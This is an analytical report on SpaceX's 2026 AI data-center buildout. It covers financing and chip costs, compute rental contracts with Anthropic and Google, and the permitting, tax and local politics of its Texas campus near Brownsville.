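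Cape Fear Advisors estimate a lower cost of $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion per GW from SpaceX's own figures. The low end divides AI's share of the smallest fourth-quarter budget by the largest increase in compute that SpaceX forecast for the quarter. It is probably too low because it misses equipment that SpaceX has not yet paid for or has financed in other ways. The high end divides SpaceX's cumulative AI capital expenditure by the 1.7 GW it had installed, which overstates the cost because some of the money went into unfinished capacity. At these rates, 10 GW would cost between $225 billion and $345 billion, still far more than SpaceX has.

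Analysts' forecasts from before the October call did not allow for spending on this scale. Gerut reports that their average forecast for SpaceX's total capital expenditure in 2028 was $197.4 billion, which would buy less than 4 GW at SemiAnalysis's price. They also expected the company's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Some analysts may have raised their forecasts since, and the forecasts may exclude chips that another company buys on SpaceX's behalf.

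SpaceX says the data centers will quickly pay for themselves. Johnsen said in August that new computing equipment was earning back its cost in less than a year, although Bavto points out that he did not say which costs he was counting. Even if he was counting all of them, SpaceX has to pay for most of a data center before the center earns anything. A site that opens in January 2027 could help pay for one that opens in December, but a site that opens in the fall would contribute little to that year's expansion.

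SpaceX will therefore need to borrow, or persuade somebody else to own the equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect high rental prices to cover part of the cost and Nvidia to help with the rest through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends its customer the money to buy its products or lets it pay later. They suggest that SpaceX decided to use only Nvidia chips for this reason. Musk explained the choice on the call by saying that Nvidia had the best AI computer. Both explanations could be true, but SemiAnalysis inferred the financing and SpaceX had not announced it.

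The evidence for borrowing against the chips is better. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026) summarizes reports by Bloomberg and Semafor that Goldman Sachs was discussing a $40 billion deal with investors led by Apollo Global Management. A separate company would buy Nvidia chips for SpaceX's use and keep the debt off SpaceX's balance sheet. Semafor put the expected yield at about 7.75% on the debt secured by the chips and 8.3% on the riskiest part, well above the rate on SpaceX's June bonds. A day later, Bloomberg reported that turbulence in credit markets had reopened talks about the price.

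Even if the deal closes, it would pay for only a small part of the plan. If computing equipment is about 70% of a data center's cost, it would cost $35 billion per GW at SemiAnalysis's price, so a $40 billion fund would equip a little over 1 GW.

SpaceX already uses a related method, selling AI equipment to investors and renting it back. It has done this in three transactions linked to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, EconoTimes reports. Accounting rules treat these transactions as loans rather than sales, so they appear on the balance sheet. SpaceX's debt totaled $38.0 billion at the end of September. Johnsen said in October that the company was discussing several other sources of debt and was confident of keeping its investment-grade credit rating.

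The supply of chips and memory is a constraint as well as money. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's chip purchases in 2027 would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current annualized revenue, while Nvidia's largest direct customer accounts for 16%. Musk said in August that memory was the industry's limiting factor, with output growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more.

A shortage of chips or credit would not necessarily stop SpaceX from acquiring land. Musk wants power and cooling ready before the GPUs, and SpaceX needs a site before it can install either. The company could buy land and apply for permits for several gigawatts in 2026, then do most of the spending and decide how many chips to install later.

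## Who would use the computing power

When The Information reported the search for sites in July, SpaceX was already renting hundreds of thousands of GPUs to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. With that many chips to spare, SpaceX had no obvious need for another data center as large as its Memphis hub. It might have wanted more capacity to rent out, or expected to need the rented chips back soon for its own models.

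### The rental contracts

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first contract in May 2026. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX was bringing the capacity online, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Anthropic at first took only Colossus 1, and the deal was later extended to Colossus 2, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown cited by Verdict. By July the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, 2026).

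Google followed in June with a contract for about 110,000 GPUs. Google could end the contract if SpaceX did not provide the chips by 30 September, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Reflection AI, a much smaller customer, is a startup that develops open-source models. It agreed to pay for GB300 chips from July, according to OODA Loop's *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open-source AI startup Reflection*.

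| Customer | Full monthly payment | Term | Exit for either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May contract) | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | July 2026 to the end of 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Unnamed | $1.11 billion | From December 2026 | Unknown |

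The evidence for the unnamed customer is the weakest. Basenor's *SpaceX Lands $13.3B/Year AI Compute Deal Starting December 2026*, published on a minor website, gives a monthly payment of $1.11 billion but no name. The deal looks very much like one that Johnsen, the chief financial officer, had mentioned on the August call. He said SpaceX had just contracted another $6.7 billion of revenue over six months, ramping up from October. Six monthly payments of $1.11 billion also come to $6.7 billion. If this is the same deal, the $13.3 billion is the annual rate of a six-month contract, and the customer may have committed to nothing after the first half of 2027.

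The customer could be Anthropic. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers its full order in December. That is $1.85 billion a month more than under the May contract, and a deal worth $1.11 billion a month would account for 60% of the increase. The Times put Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month, somewhat below the price in the June filing. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) repeats the Anthropic figure from the same Times report, so it is not independent confirmation.

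The customers have committed to much less than the headline totals. Google is committed to about six months at the full price, until the end of March 2027, which comes to $5.5 billion of its $30 billion total. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter included $14.1 billion in contracted sales, although the Anthropic and Google totals alone come to about $75 billion. SpaceX probably left out most of the revenue that customers could still cancel.

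Other customers may follow. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, The Wall Street Journal reported in July on talks about data center capacity for the Pentagon, potentially worth billions of dollars. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that Microsoft would become SpaceX's largest customer and thought it could realistically rent 3 GW at $50 billion per GW a year. They based this forecast on how much Microsoft could earn from the chips, not on a report of a signed deal.

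Renting out computing power has already greatly changed SpaceX's finances. The AI segment, which the company now calls "Super Intelligence", had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, about 52% of SpaceX's total, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Its second-quarter revenue was $2.56 billion, about a third of the total. The segment also made an operating profit of $431 million, after a loss of $1.26 billion the quarter before.

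Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, goes further and reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting out computing power. This cannot have been true in the third quarter, since the segment's 52% of revenue also includes X, Grok subscriptions and Cursor, the AI coding company that SpaceX bought. It could be about right for December, when Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI would together pay about $4.05 billion. That is about half of the $8.3 billion in monthly revenue that SpaceX's forecast of a $100 billion annual rate implies.

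### The price of a chip

Under the May contract, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year. If that covers exactly 325,000 GPUs for all 8,760 hours of the year, the price is about $5.27 per GPU-hour. Wccftech's *SpaceX locks Google into a $920 million per month compute deal* lists only 220,000 GPUs for the same money, which would raise the price to $7.78. But 220,000 is the number at Colossus 1 alone, and the contract in the prospectus covers both sites, so $5.27 is probably closer.

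The same calculation for Google gives $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice as much. Some of the difference may come from the hardware, because most of the chips at Colossus 1 are older H100s and H200s. SpaceX may also have realized in May how much it could charge.

Both prices are high. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use $3 per GPU-hour, or about $12 billion per GW a year, as a conservative rate for renting GB300s. They estimate that Anthropic or OpenAI could earn more than $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt by selling access to their models, so either company could pay several times the usual rent and still profit. SpaceX is also one of the few suppliers that can provide a large cluster within three to five months. SemiAnalysis thinks Musk sets his prices by what the chips are worth to the customer instead of what they cost him.

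### Whether new equipment pays for itself in a year

Johnsen's claim of a payback in under a year depends mainly on the rent and equipment costs. The table shows how many months of rent would cover the cost of a new gigawatt, using SemiAnalysis's conversion from hourly to annual prices. Cape Fear Advisors estimated the two lower costs from SpaceX's spending, and SemiAnalysis estimated the highest.

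| Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of $22.5 billion per GW | Cost of $34.5 billion per GW | Cost of $50 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (conservative market rate) | 23 months | 35 months | 50 months |
| $5.27 (Anthropic, May contract) | 13 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| $11.46 (Google) | 6 months | 9 months | 13 months |

These figures assume that customers rent every chip from the first day, and exclude electricity, staff and repairs. Even so, the claim holds only at roughly Google's price and either of the two lower costs.

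Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept the claim, but their numbers don't quite support it. They expect SpaceX to charge $30 billion to $50 billion per GW a year, the same range Musk had given on the August call as "just a guess" for Nvidia's next chips. At the cost they use, $50 billion per GW, payback would take 12 to 20 months. If only the computing equipment is counted, about 70% of that cost, payback would take 8 to 14 months. Johnsen may well have meant this, since he was talking about "new capital deployments for compute".

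Leaving out costs can make the payback look much too short. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates a payback of 2.2 months for the Anthropic deal, even after doubling a cost that SpaceX had disclosed and then deleted. At $1.25 billion a month, 2.2 months of rent is $2.75 billion, or less than $8,500 for each of the 325,000 GPUs. The SemiAnalysis figures imply about $110,000 per GPU for a new data center. Older chips were cheaper, but not by nearly that much, so the deleted figure can't have been the full cost of the equipment.

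SpaceX's results allow a rough check of how quickly its AI spending pays back. The AI segment's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, rose from $1.15 billion in the second quarter to $4.95 billion in the third. That is an increase of about $15 billion a year, close to the $15.8 billion that SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure in the second quarter. The spending would pay back in about a year if it had produced the whole increase, but much of the increase came from other sources. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that one customer, probably Anthropic, paid about $1.52 billion in the second quarter. At the full price, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third, partly for chips that had been running since 2024. Cursor also added revenue.

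The claim also assumes that the chip shortage lasts. A customer who can leave with 90 days' notice guarantees only about three months of rent, so even a payback period of just under a year requires customers to stay about four times that long, which they might not do. Meta was also in talks to rent computing to Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Anthropic has also announced up to 5 GW of additional capacity with Amazon and about 3.5 GW of Google's own AI chips, according to The Decoder. A Google spokesperson described Google's contract with SpaceX as "short-term" and as "bridge capacity" in *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). If these projects open on time, SpaceX's largest customers will need it less just as its new campuses start up.

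### What Grok and Cursor need

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July. On the August call, Musk said he expected Grok 4.6 the following week, Grok 4.7 about three weeks after that, and Grok 5 before the end of the year. Grok 5 seems to be the largest of these models. It was already in training at Colossus 2 in May, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes. Musk wanted its training data to include everything SpaceX had produced in a quarter century.

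In his opening remarks on the October call, Musk said SpaceX would finish the world's most powerful training cluster by the end of June 2027, with 440,000 units of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300. He did not mention Grok 5 in those remarks, but he expected the cluster to make Grok at least highly competitive, and possibly the best model available.

The cluster gives the best indication of how much power Grok's training might need. Its 440,000 Rubin units would need 0.7 to 0.9 GW if each used as much power as a GB300, but they will probably use more. The Decoder estimates that growing from 1.4 GW to 10 GW could take more than two million Rubin GPUs. That implies up to 4.3 kilowatts per GPU, or up to 1.9 GW for the cluster.

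This range fits what Musk told investors in August. When asked how much capacity SpaceX would have to withhold from customers, he said he expected "maybe 10%" of its compute to go to training Grok. If SpaceX reaches its target of 13 GW by the end of 2027, 10% would be 1.3 GW, more than all the compute it had in March 2026.

Running the models could take much more computing power. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot, an AI agent Musk compares to a virtual employee, had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November. In October, Musk said it might eventually use most of SpaceX's compute. He said he had never seen a product grow so fast and that its users were using it more each week.

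This forecast may be too high for two reasons. Musk has called the cost of serving Grok Bot's users "unsustainably high" compared with the revenue, so SpaceX may have to raise the price, limit use or make the product more efficient. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that Grok Bot passes some of its work to other companies' models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and the image generator Midjourney. SpaceX doesn't need its own chips for that work, although Anthropic may run some of it on chips it rents at Colossus.

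Cursor's needs are the hardest to estimate. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor by the end of September. Training Cursor's planned general-purpose model from scratch would take a large cluster, but Cursor could need much less if it builds on Grok. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume that the Grok and Cursor teams will use half of the compute SpaceX adds in 2027 for training. Based on their reading of the August targets, that half would be 3 to 4 GW, far more than Musk's 10%. They may have chosen a high number to keep their revenue forecast cautious, since they count no revenue from compute used for training.

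### How much of Colossus SpaceX had rented out

In July SpaceX was renting out slightly under half of its GPUs, and the rented GPUs used a little over a third of its power. This estimate uses Cleanview's count of about 770,000 GPUs and the 1.4 GW that SpaceX reported for the end of June. It also assumes that each newer chip uses 1.8 kilowatts and that Reflection AI pays the same price per chip as Google.

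| User | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 325,000 | 0.49 GW |
| Reflection AI | 18,000 | 0.03 GW |
| Google (due by 30 September) | 110,000 | 0.20 GW |
| Left for SpaceXAI | 317,000 | 0.68 GW |

SpaceXAI still had Google's share in July, or at least the part SpaceX had already installed. Once Google took over its chips, customers would have about 59% of the July total and half the power.

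A lower GPU count would make the rented share larger. The Decoder reports that SpaceX's listing documents describe about 540,000 GPUs, including at least 220,000 it still planned to install. Anthropic alone would have 60% of that total. But 540,000 chips would use less than 1 GW, so this count was probably out of date by the end of June.

SpaceXAI therefore had a lot of computing power left for itself, mostly in newer chips because Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1. This will probably still be true in December. If Anthropic pays Google's price for its additional chips, it will get about 220,000, and SpaceX's customers will be using 1.1 GW in total, or nearly 1.4 GW if the unnamed customer is somebody else. SpaceX expects to have 2.5 to 3 GW by then, so it would keep at least 1.1 GW, more than its entire capacity in March. At a lower price, Anthropic would get more chips and SpaceXAI would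 keep fewer.

### What new land would be for

One explanation for the search is that xAI had built more computing power than it could use, found that renting it out paid well, and wanted land to build more for rent. Morningstar describes the Anthropic deal as making money from "dormant capacity". Wccftech repeats an anecdotal claim that the capacity was dormant because xAI could not train Grok effectively on the mixture of chips at Colossus 1. This is plausible, because chips that train a model together have to wait for the slowest ones. However, SemiAnalysis described Colossus 1 in September 2025 as the largest fully operational cluster that worked as a single system. If the claim is true, xAI could have had spare chips at Colossus 1 and still been short of chips suited to training Grok.

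The August call seems to support this explanation, but less strongly than some coverage suggests. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that SpaceX was "reserving most future capacity for external customers". According to the transcript, Musk said far more of the compute would go to inference, "or for renting training and inference compute to others". The inference could be for Grok's own users. Musk did not say how much compute would go to SpaceX's own products and how much to its customers. By October, he thought Grok Bot might use most of the total.

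Another explanation is that renting is a stopgap until SpaceX's own models need the machines. In its May prospectus, SpaceX offered customers only "select compute capacity", which it could provide alongside its own AI work. The exit clauses also fit this explanation, since SpaceX can take back Anthropic's chips with 90 days' notice, and Google's from about the end of March.

If SpaceX had urgently needed more chips for Grok in July, taking them back from Anthropic would have been the obvious way to get them. It could have had all 325,000 by late October without spending anything on construction. Even converting existing buildings in Memphis had taken three to four months, so a new site could hardly have been faster. SpaceX instead signed $6.7 billion of new rentals in the first weeks of the quarter. Taking chips back has also become more expensive, because Anthropic's payments should make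 up more than a third of SpaceX's revenue in December.

Musk's priorities appear to have moved toward customers since then. In November he told staff that what mattered was the money each chip earned, not the models' benchmark scores, according to the Times report that Faisal summarizes. The Times cited three people familiar with the matter. Udinmwen reports that SpaceX has also sidelined Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, and that Musk has warned engineers they could lose their jobs for "wasting GPUs". If SpaceX allocates chips this way, Grok will have to compete for them with customers who pay $5 to $11 an hour.

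SpaceX's November announcement of the Texas campus gives only limited support to the stopgap explanation. Morningstar's *SpaceX Plans More Than $74 Billion in Texas, Arizona Data-Center Investments* (2026), a Dow Jones story, reports that the campus "will train frontier artificial-intelligence models", meaning models among the most capable of their time. The wording does not specify whose models. Grok is the natural guess, but Anthropic and Google also train frontier models, and Musk had talked in August about renting out compute for training. The announcement is better evidence that SpaceX wants a large, tightly connected cluster in Texas than that Grok will have it.

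None of the known contracts required new land. The chips for Google were due in September and those for Anthropic in December, too soon for a campus that had no site in July. Training Grok probably didn't require new land either, if Musk's 10% figure is about right. The Memphis area might eventually hold around 3.4 GW. Customers will be renting 1.1 to 1.4 GW in December, which would leave at least 2 GW, enough for even the highest estimate of the Rubin cluster. But if Grok and Cursor need the 3 to 4 GW that SemiAnalysis assumes, they would outgrow Memphis on their own.

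So unless SemiAnalysis is right about training, SpaceX was looking for land to serve demand it expected but did not yet have, from either new customers or Grok Bot users. It would not have to choose between them before buying a site, because the same buildings and chips can serve both.

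## The Texas site in land, tax and air-permit records

By late August 2026 SpaceX owned 444.45 acres beside the Port of Brownsville, near the southern tip of Texas, and it is now building its Texas campus there. The site is next to petroleum tank farms, roughly 13 miles west of SpaceX's launch pad. It was part of the city of Brownsville until the end of August. The land is now inside the limits of Starbase, a much smaller city that incorporated around the launch site in 2025, and press reports usually give Starbase as the campus's location.

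SpaceX needed decisions from two cities, a county and the state's environmental regulator, so most of the steps have a date.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Unknown | SpaceX buys the land and asks Brownsville to release it |
| 22 July | The Information reports that SpaceX is looking at sites in Texas |
| Probably 17 to 21 August | Brownsville's commission gives the release a first approval |
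| 29 August | The commission gives final approval |
| 8 September | SpaceX applies for an air permit |
| Between 29 August and 10 November | Starbase annexes the land |
| Early November | Brownsville's 90-day moratorium on data centers takes effect |
| 16 November | Texas issues the air permit |
| 17 November | Cameron County declines to pursue a tax abatement |
| 9 December | Starbase holds a hearing on its own tax abatement |

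### How the land left Brownsville

The earliest sign of SpaceX's request is a late August article from the local radio station KURV, *Brownsville Moves Closer To De-Annexing Land Acquired By SpaceX*. Its writer, jsalinas, reported that the city commission had approved a first reading the week before and would vote again that Saturday. SpaceX would not say publicly what it wanted the land for, except that it would not test or launch rockets there.

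The meeting on Saturday, 29 August, lasted six hours and ended in a unanimous vote, according to *SpaceX to fund Brownsville water projects in exchange for land* (Garcia, 2026). Sheila McCorkle, a SpaceX vice president, told the commissioners that Brownsville provided no services to the area and that Starbase could provide them faster and more cheaply. In return for the release, SpaceX offered the city up to $220 million for water and wastewater projects. It would put $40 million in escrow and then pay $30 million a quarter for six quarters. McCorkle said the offer would lapse unless the commissioners accepted it that day.

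The money will help pay for a wastewater reclamation project and a larger desalination plant, which together should add about 18 million gallons of water a day. Brownsville uses about 21 million gallons a day, mostly from the Rio Grande. The mayor, John Cowen Jr., told Garcia that the city could now reduce or end its reliance on the river. The city also avoids borrowing for the projects or competing for grants.

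It is harder to judge whether $220 million was a good price, because Brownsville also gave up the right to tax whatever SpaceX built. SpaceX later estimated that the project would have a taxable value of $13.8 billion in its first year. An illustrative city property tax of 0.5% would raise $69 million a year, so the $220 million would equal a little over three years of tax. Brownsville might never have collected that much, since SpaceX could have asked for an abatement or gone elsewhere. But the commissioners voted more than two months before SpaceX announced the $24 billion project. The city has since defended its decision as based on the "information and circumstances presented at the time", according to Occhino (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*.

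Starbase then annexed the land. The city was already expanding, and on 21 September it completed an annexation of 7,133 acres that took it from about 1,000 acres to about 8,100 (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026, *SpaceX’s futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation*). The campus may have been part of that expansion, or Starbase may have added it separately. The campus was inside the city by 10 November at the latest, because that week Starbase published a hearing notice for a gas-fired power plant and "supercompute" facility within its limits.

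The move put the campus out of reach of Brownsville's moratorium. Garcia's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (2026) describes the project as sidestepping the moratorium, which is true of the result but reveals little about the motive. The moratorium began about two months after the release, so SpaceX could have anticipated something like it but could not have been responding to it. SpaceX also no longer has to deal with Brownsville over zoning. SpaceX executives lead Starbase, which had only about 250 registered voters a year earlier. Because the change of city is permanent, this advantage will last longer than the moratorium, which will expire in early February unless Brownsville extends it.

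### Whether SpaceX had chosen the site by July

If SpaceX asked Brownsville for the release before 22 July, it had already chosen a site when The Information described a search. The available reporting doesn't establish this, because neither Garcia nor jsalinas dates the request. The best evidence for the purchase date is a KURV follow-up from the end of August, *Brownsville Commission Agrees To De-Annex Land Acquired By SpaceX*, which calls the land "recently acquired". The deed and Brownsville's correspondence with SpaceX should give both dates.

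The timing still suggests that SpaceX had at least shortlisted the site by July. The first reading came only about four weeks after The Information's story. If SpaceX had started from nothing on 22 July, it would have had to pick the land, buy it and get its request onto the commission's agenda in that time. By the final vote it had also negotiated a water agreement involving the city, its utility and a regional water authority. On 8 September it filed an air-permit application with a plan showing where each of 35 turbines would stand. SpaceXAI has built data centers very quickly, so all of this was possible in seven weeks, but it would have been fast even by the company's standards.

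McCorkle's statement to the commissioners, however, could mean that SpaceX was still considering alternatives at the end of August. She said that if they refused, "we will look at other opportunities at our other facilities". But she was setting a same-day deadline for a $220 million deal, and a negotiator in that position would mention alternatives whether or not the company had good ones. She did not name any, and "our other facilities" suggests places SpaceX already occupied more than new land.

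The campus fits some of what The Information's sources described. It is in Texas, SpaceX had recently acquired it, and the company is putting up new buildings, which was one of the two options in the July story. But the first phase is much smaller than the Memphis hub, though SpaceX may expand it. The campus is also not in Austin, Bastrop or Conroe, the towns named in the job advertisements. SpaceX's own listings for Starbase were better clues. Regional outlets noticed data center and power plant jobs there, including one for an engineer with experience connecting power plants to neighboring data centers, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). The article does not date the listings, so they may have appeared after July.

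No record described in this coverage connects the site to the search in The Information's story or shows SpaceX studying another site in Texas. This is only weak evidence that there were no other sites, because a company can visit or negotiate for land without filing anything public, and it can apply through another company, as appears to have happened in Arizona. The sources in July could have been describing this site, a group of sites that included it, or a separate search that is still going on. A group of sites seems most likely, because two people told The Information that SpaceX had looked at several.

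### What the air permit allows

The air-permit application is the most useful record for estimating the campus's size. A consulting firm submitted it to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality for SpaceX, with a $900 fee. The application did not mention a data center. It listed the company's primary business as "Power Generation" but gave the site's main industry code as 7374, the category for computer processing and data preparation. On 3 November, The 956 Report noted that SpaceX still had not publicly said what the plant would power. Starbase disclosed this in a hearing notice a week later.

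SpaceX plans to build the power plant in two stages:

| Stage | Turbines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 35 small units of four types, rated at 16 to 27 MW each | 748 MW |
| Permanent | 8 larger GE Vernova units, rated at 89 MW each | 708 MW |

The permanent turbines will replace the temporary ones, so the permit never allows much more than 750 MW at once. SpaceX did the same in Memphis, where small mobile turbines let it start before slower equipment arrived. In *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, Thomas (2026) reports from satellite images that SpaceX began installing the temporary units at the Texas site before it had the permit. The application gives no start date for operations.

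At Epoch AI's overhead multiplier of 1.3, all 35 turbines could run about 575 MW of computing equipment. This is an upper limit because a campus with no grid connection needs spare generators. If one of the eight permanent turbines is out for repair, the other seven can produce 620 MW, enough for about 475 MW of computing. The first stage would therefore probably support about half a gigawatt of computing, or 260,000 to 320,000 chips if they use as much power as Nvidia's GB200. The Memphis hub had two to three times as much in the first half of 2026.

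The price points to a similar size. Starbase's notice puts the initial phase at about $24 billion, which would buy 480 MW at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $50 billion per GW. At the lower costs that Cape Fear Advisors derived from SpaceX's accounts, it would buy 0.7 to 1.1 GW, more than the permitted turbines could run. EconoTimes' *SpaceX's $74 Billion-Plus Computing Plans Face Hearings in Two States* (2026) found that SpaceX described the Texas investment as more than $24 billion in one place and up to $24 billion in another. The difference is unimportant if the figure covers only the first phase, and the notice says later expansions are possible.

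The permit also limits the plant to 248 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. SpaceX proposed a limit 1.14 tons below a federal threshold of 250 tons a year. A plant above the threshold counts as a major source of pollution and must pass a longer federal review with stricter requirements. By staying below it, SpaceX could use a standard permit that Texas has written in advance for power plants.

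Companies often design plants to stay just under this threshold, which is legal but leaves almost no room for error. To stay under it while running at full output all year, the turbines would have to emit less than 0.08 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, which is low for small gas turbines. SpaceX will have to clean the exhaust very well, as its application proposes, or run the plant below capacity for part of the year. It also cannot simply add more turbines under the same limit. A campus as large as the Memphis hub would need 1.3 to 1.8 GW of power, which would very likely require the federal review that SpaceX has avoided so far.

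### The 10 GW headline

Tom's Hardware called the campus a "massive 10 gigawatt site" in a headline on 11 November. That figure is almost certainly wrong for the project SpaceX has proposed. Ten gigawatts of computing would need about 13 GW of power, 17 times what the permit allows. At $24 billion, a site that size would cost $2.4 billion per GW, about a ninth of the lowest estimate of what SpaceX pays.

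The land is probably also too small for 10 GW. At the density SpaceX plans for Arizona, about 8 MW per acre, the Texas site would hold 3.6 GW, and less in practice because the Texas campus also has to fit its own power plant. Neither Occhino nor Reuters' *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses* (2026) repeats the 10 GW figure. It may come from Musk's statement three weeks earlier that SpaceX could add about 10 GW on the ground in 2027, but that was a target for the whole company.

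The hearing on 9 December is about a tax abatement and an economic-development agreement. SpaceX already has the land and the air permit, and construction is under way, although the same headline says that the site "goes up for approval in December".

### The tax votes

SpaceX asked Cameron County for a 100% abatement of county property tax for ten years. The site was eligible because it is in a county enterprise zone, where local governments can offer tax breaks to attract investment. On 17 November the commissioners voted 3-2 against taking the request further. County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr., who heads the commission, and Commissioner Joey Lopez voted in favor, according to *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026).

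The 100% figure overstates what the county would have given up, because SpaceX proposed to make annual payments in place of some of the tax (Marigny 2026, *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request*). The commissioners were due to examine the financial details at a second meeting, but the vote canceled it. Lopez said he had wanted to see the numbers before deciding, and that the request was now dead. Without knowing the size of the proposed payments, nobody outside the negotiations can work out the net cost. It was potentially large, since each 0.1 percentage point of tax on a value of $13.8 billion is worth $13.8 million a year.

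The usual argument for a tax abatement is that the company would otherwise build elsewhere. SpaceX had weakened that argument before the vote, because it already owned the site and had installed some of the turbines. On 12 November it also announced that the project had created more than 3,000 construction jobs, over half of the 5,550 it had projected in its application to the county. SpaceX could still spend less on later phases, or put them elsewhere, if taxes are high. Morningstar reports that the announcement called for a "stable, competitive, and supportive policy environment", which reads like a warning that it might do so. But the county had little reason to think its vote would stop the first phase, and Marigny confirms that SpaceX remains free to build.

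Starbase's hearing is likely to go better for SpaceX, given who runs the city, but it will matter less. A Texas city can waive only its own property tax, so Starbase cannot replace the abatement that the county refused. Starbase's taxes also pay largely for services that SpaceX and its employees use, so the company would benefit from part of any city tax it paid.

### Residents' objections and SpaceX's replies

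The first complaints concerned the speed and secrecy of the land deal. One resident, Uriel Gavito, asked the Brownsville commissioners why they were rushing and why they were meeting on a Saturday. *Activists call foul over SpaceX's secretive and rushed land deal with Brownsville* (Koithan, 2026) reported similar objections from activists a few days later. The activists had a good case, because the commissioners permanently gave up control of the land, on a deadline SpaceX had set, before the public knew what the company would build.

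The South Texas Environmental Justice Network has since announced a protest against the campus itself. According to Occhino, the group argues that the project would pollute the air, use up water and raise residents' energy bills.

SpaceX's main response to concerns about utility bills is that the campus will generate its own electricity and take none from the public grid. This addresses the most common complaint about data centers, that other customers end up paying for new power lines and plants. The campus will still buy a lot of natural gas, but a 750 MW plant would use well under 1% of US gas production, so the effect on gas prices should be small.

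Burning gas beside Brownsville also strengthens the complaint about pollution, because a campus on the grid would draw much of its power from plants elsewhere. If SpaceX keeps to the limit of 248 tons a year, emissions will be low for a plant of this size, but they will be new to the area.

On water, SpaceX points to the $220 million, of which it had provided $40 million by 12 November, according to EconoTimes. If the projects work as planned, they will add a great deal to the region's supply. The net effect also depends on how much water the campus will use, and SpaceX's replies in this coverage do not include a figure.

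The company also promises more than 500 permanent jobs, which is few for an investment of about $48 million per job. Most of the employment will be in construction and will end once the site is built. Janie Melendez, a local teacher and former member of the Texas Republican Party's executive committee, supports SpaceX because many people in the area need work. She added that her home had tripled in value since the company arrived. Such increases are good for owners but tend to push up rents and property taxes.

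### What a new governor could stop

The Texas election on 3 November made the campus's later phases less certain. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to pause data center permits until the legislature passes stronger protections. Morningstar reports that Musk had spent more than $440 million supporting Republicans in the midterms, including over $150 million on an unsuccessful Senate campaign in Texas. Hinojosa is therefore unlikely to feel much goodwill toward SpaceX.

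Abbott had already shown that a governor can hold up permits. In September, about two weeks after SpaceX applied, he told the state's environmental regulator to pause all permits related to data centers. Thomas, who writes for Cleanview, saw no new permits for data center gas plants for almost two months. The regulator resumed issuing permits in the week of 16 November, and SpaceX's was among the first. Abbott was due to leave office on 19 January. By 20 November the regulator had approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants, according to Thomas's follow-up article. *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, criticizes the regulator for resuming without telling the public.

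Hinojosa could try to give the regulator the same instruction as Abbott, but it might be slower to comply. The governor appoints its three commissioners to staggered six-year terms, so Abbott's appointees will probably still be in the majority for some time. Canceling a permit already issued is harder than delaying a new one, because the regulator would need legal grounds, such as a violation, and SpaceX could challenge the decision in court. Opponents might argue that SpaceX broke the rules by installing turbines early. Morningstar reports that Wall Street analysts largely expect Hinojosa to let projects continue if they have permits or have broken ground. SpaceX's first phase meets both conditions. She also has no direct control over the tax decisions, which the county and Starbase make.

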